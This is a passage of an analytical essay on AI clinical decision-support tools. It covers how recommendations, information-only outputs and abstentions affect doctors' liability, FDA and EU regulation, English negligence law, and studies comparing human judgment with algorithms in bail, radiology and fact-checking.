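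The calculation assumes that jurors judge a doctor who received no recommendation somewhere between the other two. They might instead treat her like any doctor who made a judgment call, or they might ask why she didn't get a second opinion after the software gave no recommendation.

### Six versions of a consultation

The most detailed evidence on how doctors see this comes from the Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) project, the study behind the white paper by Lawton and colleagues. Its team watched 21 clinicians from the British health service, ranging from specialty trainees to consultants, in mock consultations with actors. The clinicians had to decide whether to start a patient with diabetes on insulin, or whether to advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean section. The team simulated the AI by writing its outputs in advance.

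The team compared six arrangements:

- **No AI:** an ordinary consultation.
- **Recommendation only:** the clinician accepts or replaces the AI's recommendation.
- **Information only:** the AI highlights useful facts and risks but recommends nothing.
- **Recommendation and information:** the clinician gets both.
- **AI decides with the patient:** the AI talks to the patient and they agree on a decision, which the clinician can approve or reject.
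- **AI talks first:** the AI talks to the patient, then passes the conversation and a recommendation to the clinician, who sees the patient before deciding.

Each clinician worked through three cases, each with a different patient and one of the six arrangements. In each specialty, the AI's recommendation matched clinical guidance in one case and conflicted with it in another. In the remaining case, the right answer was unclear, and the AI offered only one of the reasonable options.

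Clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. They liked having the AI supply risk figures they could not remember, and being able to show those figures to the patient. They complained that recommendations oversimplified complicated cases and overlooked things like a woman's trauma from an earlier birth. When the AI favored a vaginal birth, against guidance, one obstetrician kept wondering whether she was wrong. In an Alan Turing Institute survey that Lawton and colleagues cite, 54% of 929 doctors said they would be confident ignoring an AI they disagreed with, though disagreeing seems to be harder with a patient in the room.

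The preference is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only about ten consultations with actors were information-only, so at most about half of the clinicians tried that arrangement, and the support for it comes mainly from interview quotations. One clinician most trusted "the one with least information", meaning the bare recommendation.

Removing the recommendation also didn't solve every problem. One clinician called disagreement "unpleasant", one of the strongest descriptions of it in the white paper, which labels the consultation as information-only. If that label is correct, the clinician had found an implicit recommendation in the information and felt guilty about rejecting it. Another clinician felt like a "vessel" for passing on facts in one consultation with a recommendation and one without, and felt freer with no AI at all.

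### Who the clinicians and patients would blame

All the clinicians expected to be liable for any harm, though one could imagine an exception if the AI read the notes, made the decision and dealt with the patient without any clinician. But when the clinicians could approve a decision that the AI and the patient had already reached, all of them asked to see the patient first.

After each consultation, the actors said whom they would hold responsible if they came to harm. They could name more than one party.

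| What the clinician had | Clinician | Patient | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67% | 33% | n/a |
| Recommendation only | 91% | 27% | 18% |
| Information only | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Recommendation and information | 62% | 23% | 38% |
| AI talks first | 80% | 40% | 20% |

The gap between 60% and 91% is weak evidence that information-only tools protect clinicians. The percentages fit groups of only 9 to 13 consultations, so they represent about 6 actors out of 10 and 10 out of 11. Even if the arrangements made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in seven. The figure for a recommendation with information is 62%, almost the same as for information alone, so any reduction in blame could come just as easily from the presence of information as from the absence of a recommendation.

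Many of the actors also had little basis for judging the AI's part, because in 41 of the 53 consultations the clinician didn't tell them about an AI. That total appears to include the nine consultations without one. Real patients who never learn about the software are unlikely to blame it.

Other clinicians, 27 or 28 depending on the part of the white paper, then read transcripts of the consultations and judged them as professional peers. They completed 81 reviews, but Lawton and colleagues report only 67 answers on responsibility. In 30 of those, reviewers named the clinician alone. In another 18, they gave an answer outside the listed options, most often that it would depend on the kind of harm. Four of the 18 answers named the hospital trust, including one from a reviewer of an information-only consultation who blamed the hospital and the team that had chosen to use AI. Peers may therefore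 spread responsibility more widely than the clinicians in the consultations expected.

### The liability sink

*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, by members of the same group, explains why clinicians might end up with nearly all the liability. The name comes from the heat sink, a part that draws heat away from a machine. The argument has several steps:

1. A system turns a patient's electronic records into a recommendation, and the clinician has to accept or replace it.
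2. She doesn't know how the system reached it. For example, she may not know that a diabetes tool is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.
3. The system still influences her, because a conflicting recommendation makes her doubt her own assessment.
4. If the patient comes to harm, suing her is cheaper and easier than proving a fault in the software, and her employer can usually afford to pay.
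5. She therefore becomes a liability sink.

The employer's money doesn't fully protect her, because a claim of this kind still requires showing that she was at fault. The paper adds that clinicians involved in serious errors can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. They often cope by learning from what went wrong, which is harder if nobody can explain the software's mistake.

The paper compares clinicians to drivers using Tesla's Autopilot. In many collisions, according to the paper, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to do anything. This is closer to a deferral than a recommendation, and it shows that an AI can create a liability sink by handing a decision back. If the system defers to a doctor at the end of a ten-minute appointment, she has more time than those drivers, but perhaps not enough to look up the evidence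 she expected the system to supply.

This argument leads to the white paper's first two recommendations, which are to limit AI tools to providing information until governments revise product liability (the rules on harm from defective products). Lawton and colleagues want clinicians to remain liable but to share that liability with developers and others responsible for a system. They think this would also press developers to build better tools. The study's funder, the MPS Foundation, supports research on the risks clinicians face, so the proposals' focus on protecting clinicians isn't surprising.

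Lawton and colleagues also warn hospitals against accidentally turning an information tool into a recommender. If a hospital's protocol says that everyone above a 5% stroke risk must receive a blood thinner, then a score of 6% is an instruction to prescribe one, even if the software's maker meant the score only as information.

### What the doctor would still have to explain

Even the paper on liability sinks concedes that tools without recommendations "may not remove liability". It argues that clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they understood and controlled. Whether they would also have less to answer for is doubtful. If the untreated patient has a stroke, a lawyer could ask the doctor a different question about each of the four outputs from the original example:

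- After "start apixaban": why did you override the system?
- After the risk score: why did you leave a 6% risk of stroke untreated?
- After the list of evidence: why did the estimate of 295 falls a year not persuade you?
- After the deferral message: why did you not ask a colleague?

The first question is probably the hardest, because it makes the doctor look as if she rejected the right answer. She doesn't face that question with an information-only tool, which is a benefit if her judgment was sound. But the score and the list are also on record, and she has to explain what she did with them. One obstetrician in the study expected this, saying that if a panel of experts saw that the relevant facts were in the patient's notes, "they'd say oh, she made the wrong decision".

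The case for removing recommendations also depends on two claims that are hard to reconcile. Lawton and colleagues say that clinicians will be liable whether they accept or reject a recommendation, but also that rejecting one leaves them in a worse position. If the chance of liability is the same either way, a recommendation adds stress and extra questions but no legal risk, so removing it can't reduce that risk. If rejecting advice is riskier than accepting it, as the mock-juror study suggests, removing recommendations does change the risk, but it also takes away the safer option of following good advice. Albright's evidence from Kentucky suggests that some decision-makers would miss that protection.

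The white paper describes another solution, which lets the doctor keep seeing the AI's recommendations. A hospital could refuse to buy a system that recommends treatments unless the company agrees to cover or share the losses when a clinician follows a harmful recommendation. As described, though, this protects the doctor only when she follows the advice, so it would give her one more reason not to disagree with it.

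## How the law separates information from recommendation

A hospital and a software company can negotiate who pays for harmful advice, but the company must first decide whether to offer advice, and that decision depends partly on the law. In the United States, the form of a tool's output can determine whether the company needs a regulator's permission to sell it. Under European data protection law, how heavily people rely on the output matters more than its form, so leaving out a recommendation protects the company less. In English negligence law, a doctor's liability depends on whether she behaved reasonably, and if she did, her patient may have to bear the loss.

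### When software becomes a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and some software counts as a device. A company may need the FDA's clearance or approval before it can sell such software, which costs time and money. In 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains, exempt software has to meet four criteria:

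1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a tracing of the heartbeat.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

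The third criterion allows recommendations, so the statute itself gives companies little reason to withhold them. The FDA gave them a reason in 2022, when it interpreted the criterion to distinguish software that supports a clinician's judgment from software that directs it. Under that interpretation, software could list and even rank treatment options and still count as support, but software that gave a single treatment or diagnosis was directing the clinician and was therefore a device.

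In 2022, the FDA also treated software that produces risk scores as regulated. It considered a 6% chance of a stroke a "specific" output, just like "start apixaban", even though the score doesn't name an action. The FDA was therefore roughly separating software that gives one answer from software that gives several, rather than prediction from recommendation.

The FDA's reason was that it thought a single answer makes automation bias more likely. The experiments on houses and meals partly support this, but they also suggest that hiding a correct verdict has a drawback, which the FDA doesn't mention in its explanation of the criterion.

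FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores it must be ready to defend its own reading of the statute. According to the law firm Covington, critics complained that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. The complaint was reasonable when applied to lists of options, because the 2022 interpretation seemed to require several options even when only one was appropriate, so a company could stay exempt by adding worse treatments to the screen.

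In January 2026, the FDA replaced this guidance with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The new version is more lenient, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that software that gives a single output still fails the third criterion. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Because this is a choice about enforcement, the FDA could withdraw it later.

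### The same patient under both versions

One of the FDA's examples in 2022 was software that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a heart-monitor report and gives the clinician a ranked list of treatments, which the FDA said would meet the third criterion. The example fits the 84-year-old patient well, and changing what the screen shows makes it clear which outputs meet the criteria under each version. The table assumes that the software meets the other criteria unless its output prevents that.

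| What the doctor sees | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Published studies that match the patient's records | Exempt | Exempt |
| A ranked list of treatments | Exempt | Exempt |
| "Start apixaban" | Device | Device, but no enforcement if it is the only clinically appropriate option |
| A 6% risk of stroke in the next year | Device | Probably no enforcement |
| A risk of stroke in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |

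The software can use the diagnosis because somebody has already interpreted the recording. If it analyzed the heartbeat itself, it would be a device under the first criterion, whatever it displayed.

"Start apixaban" probably stays regulated for this patient. The evidence on frail people who fall supports two reasonable decisions, so a blood thinner isn't clearly the only appropriate option. For a fitter patient with a similar risk of stroke, it might be. The FDA's new policy therefore makes it easier to give a recommendation when the doctor needs it least. This makes some sense, because a recommendation is less likely to impose the company's values on a patient when only one option is acceptable. But a cautious company still has a reason to show a list of options, because the FDA, as Covington notes, didn't explain how developers should decide when only one is appropriate.

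The entry for the 6% score is less certain. Gonzalez and Newberger quote an example in which the FDA won't enforce the rules on software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would need review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic data without established relevance. A one-year forecast seems not to need review, but it's unclear whether a one-week forecast would.

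Deferring to the doctor on this patient presumably makes little regulatory difference, because a system that recommends a single drug to other patients' doctors still has a regulated function.

The legal treatment of ranked lists is harder to justify. Putting apixaban at the top is an implicit recommendation, and a hurried doctor may look no further. Someone also had to decide how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke to rank the treatments. A company can thus avoid the regulation that a plain "start apixaban" would bring by offering a ranked list instead, while keeping much of its influence over the decision.

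### What the doctor has to be able to check

The fourth criterion deals more directly with the doctor's ability to judge. In 2022, the FDA recommended that exempt software or its labeling explain in plain language which patients it is for, what information it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in validation studies. The FDA also recommended that the output mention missing data. A doctor could then find out whether the studies behind a ranking included frail patients, and whether the software had a record of the four falls.

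In the 2026 version, the FDA asks for much the same information but puts more weight on usability. It tells companies to put the most relevant details first and avoid overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA now expects less detailed disclosures, which would help companies keep their methods private. A shorter explanation would also help a doctor who has ten minutes per patient, as long as it includes any limitation that matters for the patient being treated.

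Software for urgent decisions can't use the exemption, because the FDA thinks clinicians won't have time to review the reasons. This fits the experience of the trauma clinicians, who had often moved on before a recommendation appeared.

The criterion may also affect who gets the blame. To qualify for the exemption, a company has to design its software so that the doctor relies mainly on her own judgment. If the patient then has a stroke, the company can argue that it expected her to judge for herself. The exemption doesn't determine who pays, but it makes that argument easier and could bring the doctor closer to being the liability sink that the York researchers describe.

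Patients and their families get no such exemption. The FDA says software that gives them recommendations meets the definition of a device, although it has other policies of not enforcing every rule. The patient's son could therefore find it harder to get a ranked list of treatments than her doctor, even though he needs the help more. Covington reports that the 2026 guidance announced nothing new about health chatbots or symptom checkers. That uncertainty gives chatbot companies a legal motive for rules like OpenAI's default against definitive medical advice, in addition to any concern for the user.

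### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, tried to defend itself by saying that it only supplied information. It gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. After a lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said that its partners made the actual decisions.

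The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a score could be such a decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the judges said yes, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. They reasoned as follows:

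1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability about a person.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically.
3. The score affected OQ significantly, because banks refused consumers with low scores in almost all cases.

The judges also worried that two companies could avoid the law by dividing the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank usually couldn't explain it because it wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

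A score that counts as a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also have safeguards, including a way to get a human to intervene and to challenge the result. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that these duties fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The CJEU didn't ban credit scores. It left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorized them, which that court seriously doubted.

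Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal blog, stresses that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behaved. By that standard, many risk scores outside credit are probably not decisions. The American judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied often disagreed with their algorithm. A doctor who weighs a stroke score against frailty and the patient's wishes also isn't doing what SCHUFA's banks did.

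But Lawton and colleagues warn about hospital protocols that would require a blood thinner for any risk above 5%. Under such a protocol, the 6% score almost determines the treatment, so the software company may be making an automated decision even though its software hasn't changed. It would then face stricter rules than SCHUFA, because the GDPR places extra limits on automated decisions based on health data.

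The two legal tests therefore give companies different incentives. The FDA mainly considers what a company intends its software to do, which the company can control through design and labeling. The CJEU looked at what the recipient did with the score. A company that wants to stay outside the European rule would do better to make sure that lenders consider other evidence, which would also give applicants a real chance of a different answer. Removing the word "refuse" from the screen may not be enough.

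The result might differ if SCHUFA gave no score at all for people with short credit histories. If a bank's computer then refused all of them, the bank would presumably be making the automated decision. The applicants would be no better off, but the duty to explain would have moved from the agency to the bank.

### Oversight and defective products in the EU

The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, and override or disregard its output. The requirement covers systems that supply information as well as those that recommend, so a company can't avoid it by leaving out the recommendation. But it will help a doctor only if she has the time and information to oversee the system.

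The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The duty was due to apply to it from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed that date to December 2, 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the obligation itself hasn't changed. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The National Law Review includes medical devices in that group. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready.

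The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. To claim compensation, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. This is close to the reform that Lawton and colleagues want for Britain, although an EU directive won't change the law in England.

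Making it easier to sue software companies could lead developers to withhold recommendations instead of building better tools. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A patient who takes the wrong drug because of a recommendation can point to the faulty advice. It's harder to argue that a tool sold as a reference list was defective for not making a recommendation, though a list that left out a well-known danger might be.

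### What a doctor has to tell her patient

If the software company isn't liable, the patient's main claim is usually against the doctor or hospital for negligence. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains how English law would approach this claim. Under the basic test, from the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. A 1997 case, *Bolitho*, added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so a doctor can't defend an illogical practice just by finding colleagues who share it.

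The test allows responsible doctors to disagree. Some would give the 84-year-old patient a blood thinner, and others might judge her too frail. If the doctor has weighed the risks and has defensible reasons for her decision, a court could find that she wasn't negligent either way, even if the patient then had a stroke.

The doctor also has to tell the patient enough to make an informed choice. Since the *Montgomery* case in 2015, English law has required doctors to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz adds that doctors must disclose even a 1 to 2% risk of paralysis from an operation. A 6% yearly risk of stroke and the danger of a serious bleed would surely count too. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and any important uncertainty. If she leaves out a material risk that would have changed the patient's mind, she may be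 negligent even if the treatment was medically sound.

Berz describes this as a duty to enable the patient to act for herself. The duty is about what the patient knows, and doesn't obviously require the doctor to say "I would take the drug". It also doesn't depend on what an AI shows the doctor, so if the AI lists the risk of bleeding but leaves out the risk of stroke, the doctor doesn't fulfil the duty by just passing on the list.

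An information-only tool could help a doctor meet this duty by supplying risk figures to show the patient. A recommendation can't replace those figures, because a patient who hears only that "the computer suggests apixaban" hasn't learned the risks.

### Does silence change the standard of care?

Berz argues that an AI's better average performance doesn't by itself oblige a doctor to follow it. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor on a particular patient. Berz proposes that a doctor should have a duty to engage with the AI's advice only if regulators have approved the system, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced a particular output. A doctor who departs from the advice when these conditions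 hold should be able to explain why. This is a proposal for how courts should apply existing principles, and judges may not adopt all of it.

When the AI gives no recommendation, the doctor has no AI advice to depart from. The usual standard should then apply, which is the conduct of a reasonable doctor in her position. English judges already rely on clinical guidelines as evidence of reasonable practice, and a doctor who departs from them without explanation risks a finding of negligence. If a guideline recommends a blood thinner for patients like hers, she'll have to explain a decision not to prescribe it, whether or not the AI repeated the recommendation.

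The system's reason for not making a recommendation could still matter. Under English law, a doctor who knows more than usual is expected to act on that knowledge. If the screen shows that the system has too little data on patients who fall, a court could ask why she didn't consult a specialist. Berz notes that English courts have already been willing to criticize doctors for not using available diagnostic technology when a small chance of serious harm made that choice illogical. A doctor wouldn't need to take extra care because of a message that appears for every patient.

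An unexplained deferral is harder to classify. The collapsed-lung experiment suggests that deferred cases can be riskier than average, but a doctor can't reasonably act on that pattern unless someone has told her about it. A company that knows its system defers more often on dangerous cases should tell doctors. Otherwise, a doctor may be held responsible for missing a warning she couldn't have recognized.

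Berz would also make companies and hospitals keep better records. She argues that courts can draw an adverse inference when a party loses or withholds information it controlled. She doesn't apply this argument specifically to an AI that declines to recommend, but it could be extended to one. Records could then show whether the system had no useful answer or had a good one that was hidden. If a hospital's records show that the system calculated a 99% probability that the patient needed treatment but its settings kept this from the doctor, the doctor's decision looks more reasonable and the choice of settings looks worse. If nobody kept those records, a court might hold the gap against whoever should have kept them.

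### Who ends up with the loss

When an AI declines to recommend, the patient can easily be the one who bears the loss, though legal discussions often concentrate on the doctor. To be compensated for a stroke, she has to prove that someone breached a duty and that the breach probably caused it. If the doctor made a defensible choice and the software had no defect, neither the doctor nor the software company owes her compensation. Withholding a recommendation may therefore protect the company without making the doctor liable.

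An invented example shows how this can distort what companies offer. Doctors use a tool for 10,000 patients. If the tool only provides information, they make 400 harmful mistakes. If it recommends, they make 300, including 120 in which they followed its wrong advice. Suppose one in ten of those 120 cases leads to a successful $500,000 claim against the company, and nobody successfully sues the company for leaving out a recommendation.

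| | Information only | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed by mistakes | 400 | 300 |
| Successful claims against the company | 0 | 12 |
| Cost to the company | $0 | $6 million |

Recommending would spare 100 patients at a cost to the company of $60,000 each, which is cheap if the harm is a stroke. The $6 million would also compensate people who were injured. But a company that considers only its own costs will provide information instead, and 100 more patients will be harmed.

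Hospitals could correct this by together paying an extra $6 million for the better tool, which would leave the company no financial reason to withhold recommendations. They may not be willing to, because it is difficult to show a hospital which of its patients would have avoided a stroke if the screen had displayed a recommendation. The example also assumes that recommendations improve decisions overall. If they caused more mistakes than they prevented, it would be good that the threat of lawsuits discourages the company from making them.

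## Ways to divide judgment between person and machine

A hospital that buys an AI system also has to decide when doctors see its output. With the same software, a doctor might read "start apixaban" before she has thought about the patient or only after she has made up her mind. The order affects who actually makes the judgment and how much anyone can find out if the patient comes to harm. The table compares five arrangements.

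| Arrangement | Who judges | What record remains | Who has to give reasons | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends first | The person, starting from the AI's answer | The recommendation and whether the person followed it | The person, mostly when she overrides; the company for bad advice | She agrees without checking, or overrides good advice |
| The person commits first, then sees the AI's view | The person, twice | Her first judgment, the AI's view and her final decision | The person for any change of mind; the company for the advice that prompted it | She enters a careless first answer, or clings to a wrong one |
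| The AI gives evidence only | The person, using facts the maker selected | The evidence on the screen and the decision | The person for the decision; the company for the selection | A slanted list steers her without her noticing |
| The AI abstains on uncertain cases | The person on hard cases; often the AI, in effect, on the rest | Often just a blank for the hard cases | The person for the hard cases; whoever set the abstention rule | She misreads the blank, or does no better than the AI |
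| The AI's view stays hidden until after the decision | The person alone | Two independent judgments | The person for the decision; the hospital for hiding the view | A correct warning comes too late |

Hiding the AI's view suits a hospital that is trying out a new tool. After six months, the hospital would know how often the tool disagreed with its doctors, without the tool having influenced any of them. The arrangement becomes hard to defend once the tool has proved reliable. If the tool gives a 99% probability that a patient needs a blood thinner, someone should tell the doctor while she can still phone the patient and change the prescription.

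### What an investigator could reconstruct

Suppose an AI advises a doctor against prescribing apixaban to her 84-year-old patient because the patient has had four falls. The doctor leaves the patient untreated, and three months later the patient has a stroke.

If the AI recommended first, the log might show that its advice against a drug appeared at 10:02 and that the doctor accepted it at 10:03. The log would look the same whether she had already decided against the drug or had planned to prescribe it and deferred to the AI.

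If the doctor recorded her decision before the AI gave its advice, the log might show that she entered "start apixaban" at 10:04 because the patient fears a stroke more than a bleed. It might then show that the AI advised against the drug, and that at 10:07 she changed her decision and wrote "falls" as the reason.

| The investigator's question | AI recommends first | Doctor commits first |
|---|---|---|
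| What would the doctor have done alone? | Unknown | Prescribed apixaban |
| Did the advice change her decision? | Unknown | Almost certainly |
| What changed her mind? | Unknown, unless she wrote it down | The falls |

The investigator could now ask the company why its system gave the falls so much weight, despite the 295-falls estimate. The fuller record partly protects the doctor, but it also shows that she had a good reason to prescribe the drug and changed her mind within three minutes. If her first entry had been "no treatment", the AI would only have confirmed her view, and the company would have much less to explain.

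Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's takes effort, and a busy doctor may type whatever she expects the AI to say. She may also make less use of the AI's correct answers, as people seem to have done in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. A hospital could reasonably reserve this arrangement for decisions that are both uncertain and dangerous to get wrong.

### The record an abstaining system should leave

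When a system abstains, an investigator needs to know at least that it abstained, why, and what it would otherwise have said. For this patient, a useful record might contain:

- The message on the doctor's screen, and the time it appeared.
- The reason for abstaining: too few patients over 80 with repeated falls in the training data.
- The withheld answer: "start apixaban", with a 58% estimated chance of being the better choice.
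- The rule: the system answers only when it is at least 85% sure.
- The name of whoever set the rule, and the date.

The reason for a deferral matters most to the doctor, who should see it when the AI defers. The clinicians who saw an unexplained deferral missed more of the treatments that patients needed, and a reason such as "too few patients like this one" would be harder to misread as "no treatment needed". The doctor doesn't necessarily need to see the withheld answer, but an investigator does.

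Storing the answer risks hindsight bias. After a stroke, a hidden recommendation to start apixaban looks damning, even though the AI's 58% confidence was only a little better than chance. The record should therefore always include the confidence with the answer. A company might prefer to store neither, but Berz's argument that courts can draw an adverse inference from missing records would give it a reason to keep both.

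Records of deferrals are more informative when reviewed together. Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 deferrals and finds that its doctors chose well in 720 of them, while the withheld answers would have been right in 600. The system was then right to defer. If the withheld answers would have been right in 850, the deferral rule was too strict, and patients received 130 fewer good decisions than they would have without deferral.

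That review requires knowing which decisions were right, and often nobody can observe this. If the doctor withholds the drug and the patient has a stroke, nobody can be sure that the drug would have prevented it. Researchers who compare judges with algorithms have a similar problem, because they can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

### Do people improve on the algorithm?

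Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem for bail decisions. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain, and went against the recommendation in 18% of cases.

A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release fewer people overall, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the disagreement about who is risky tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge $j$ with the algorithm at the same release rate:

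$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

$M_j$ is the share of the defendants released by judge $j$ who then missed court or were arrested again. $M_{s(j)}$ is what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 13 of them miss court or are arrested again, which is 16.25%. If the algorithm's 80 would have included 11 such people, or 13.75%, her judgment raised the share by 2.5 percentage points.

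The difficulty is estimating the 11, because the judge jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released. The study relies on the fact that, within a given shift, chance largely determines which judge hears a case. The method has four steps:

1. Take all the defendants whose scores fall below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of these defendants she released and how many of those got into trouble.
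3. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Because the judges see similar mixes of defendants, the end of the line estimates how the whole group would have behaved if released.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's expected result at each release rate.

The line needs only a short extension for low-risk groups because some judges released nearly everyone in them. A more cautious version of the method, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge, gave similar results.

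On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than someone releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 40% to nearly 100%.

The result about random choice follows from two of the study's figures. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Judges released 83% of defendants, so these figures imply that about 9% of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct if released. That 9% could easily be off by ten points in either direction, but it is no evidence that the judges were jailing the right people.

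The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The difference seems to lie in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have, since they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and used the information in the risk score in much the same way. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

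Judges' skill also tended to persist. On average, a judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. Good records could therefore help a court decide whose overrides to trust, although Angelova and colleagues warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for that.

The judges worked in conditions that made it hard to use judgment. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. The study shows what discretion added under those conditions, and judges with more time might have added more. The study also counts only misconduct as an error, which fits the judges' legal instructions but leaves out the harm to people jailed needlessly.

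Doctors who treat atrial fibrillation may not do much better. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues, which found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But some patients fear a stroke more than a bleed, which is a good reason to depart from a guideline and may never appear in the data. Angelova and colleagues also cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

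### Radiologists and fact-checkers

A person with useful knowledge still has to combine it with the AI's prediction, and many people do this badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the conditions the radiologists were looking for have no definitive test, so the researchers compared their assessments with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

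The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. Confident predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy, and uncertain ones reduced it.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, and they treated it as independent evidence when it wasn't. Suppose a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the AI predicts pneumonia because of the same shadow. She becomes more confident, as if the AI had found a second piece of evidence. The researchers conclude that as long as people make these mistakes, the best system would give most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

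The researchers could identify the mistakes only because, in some versions of the experiment, the same radiologist assessed the same patient with and without the AI. A hospital that records only the final decision can't tell whether its doctors make the same mistakes.

In a separate fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues measured how well different ways of dividing judgment between people and AI worked. People recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o, now an old model.

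| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
| People see a rough three-level version of the estimate | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest alone | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

People who had the final say on every statement were less accurate than the AI deciding alone, even when they could see its estimate. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. They trusted the AI about as much as they should have, but they didn't follow it enough, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found themselves.

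The AI's uncertain estimates did no harm here, though they did harm the radiologists. One likely reason is that people in the fact-checking experiment could search the web and the AI could not, so they had different evidence, while the radiologists and their AI looked at the same image. A hospital should therefore be more willing to show doctors an uncertain prediction when they have information the AI lacks, such as the patient's account of her falls, than when they have only the chart the AI has processed.

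The figures also change as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best mix of person and AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They based this estimate on the earlier data on people, not a new experiment. If the same happens in medicine, accuracy will become a weak reason for letting the doctor decide, and the case for doing so will depend more on the patient's values and on having someone who can answer for the result.

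### Having to answer for the decision

Accountability might make people use AI more carefully, depending on what they have to answer for. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review, the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience will judge how they reached the decision and not just how it turned out. People who already know what the audience wants tend to agree with it, while those who have to justify a decision they have already made tend to defend it.

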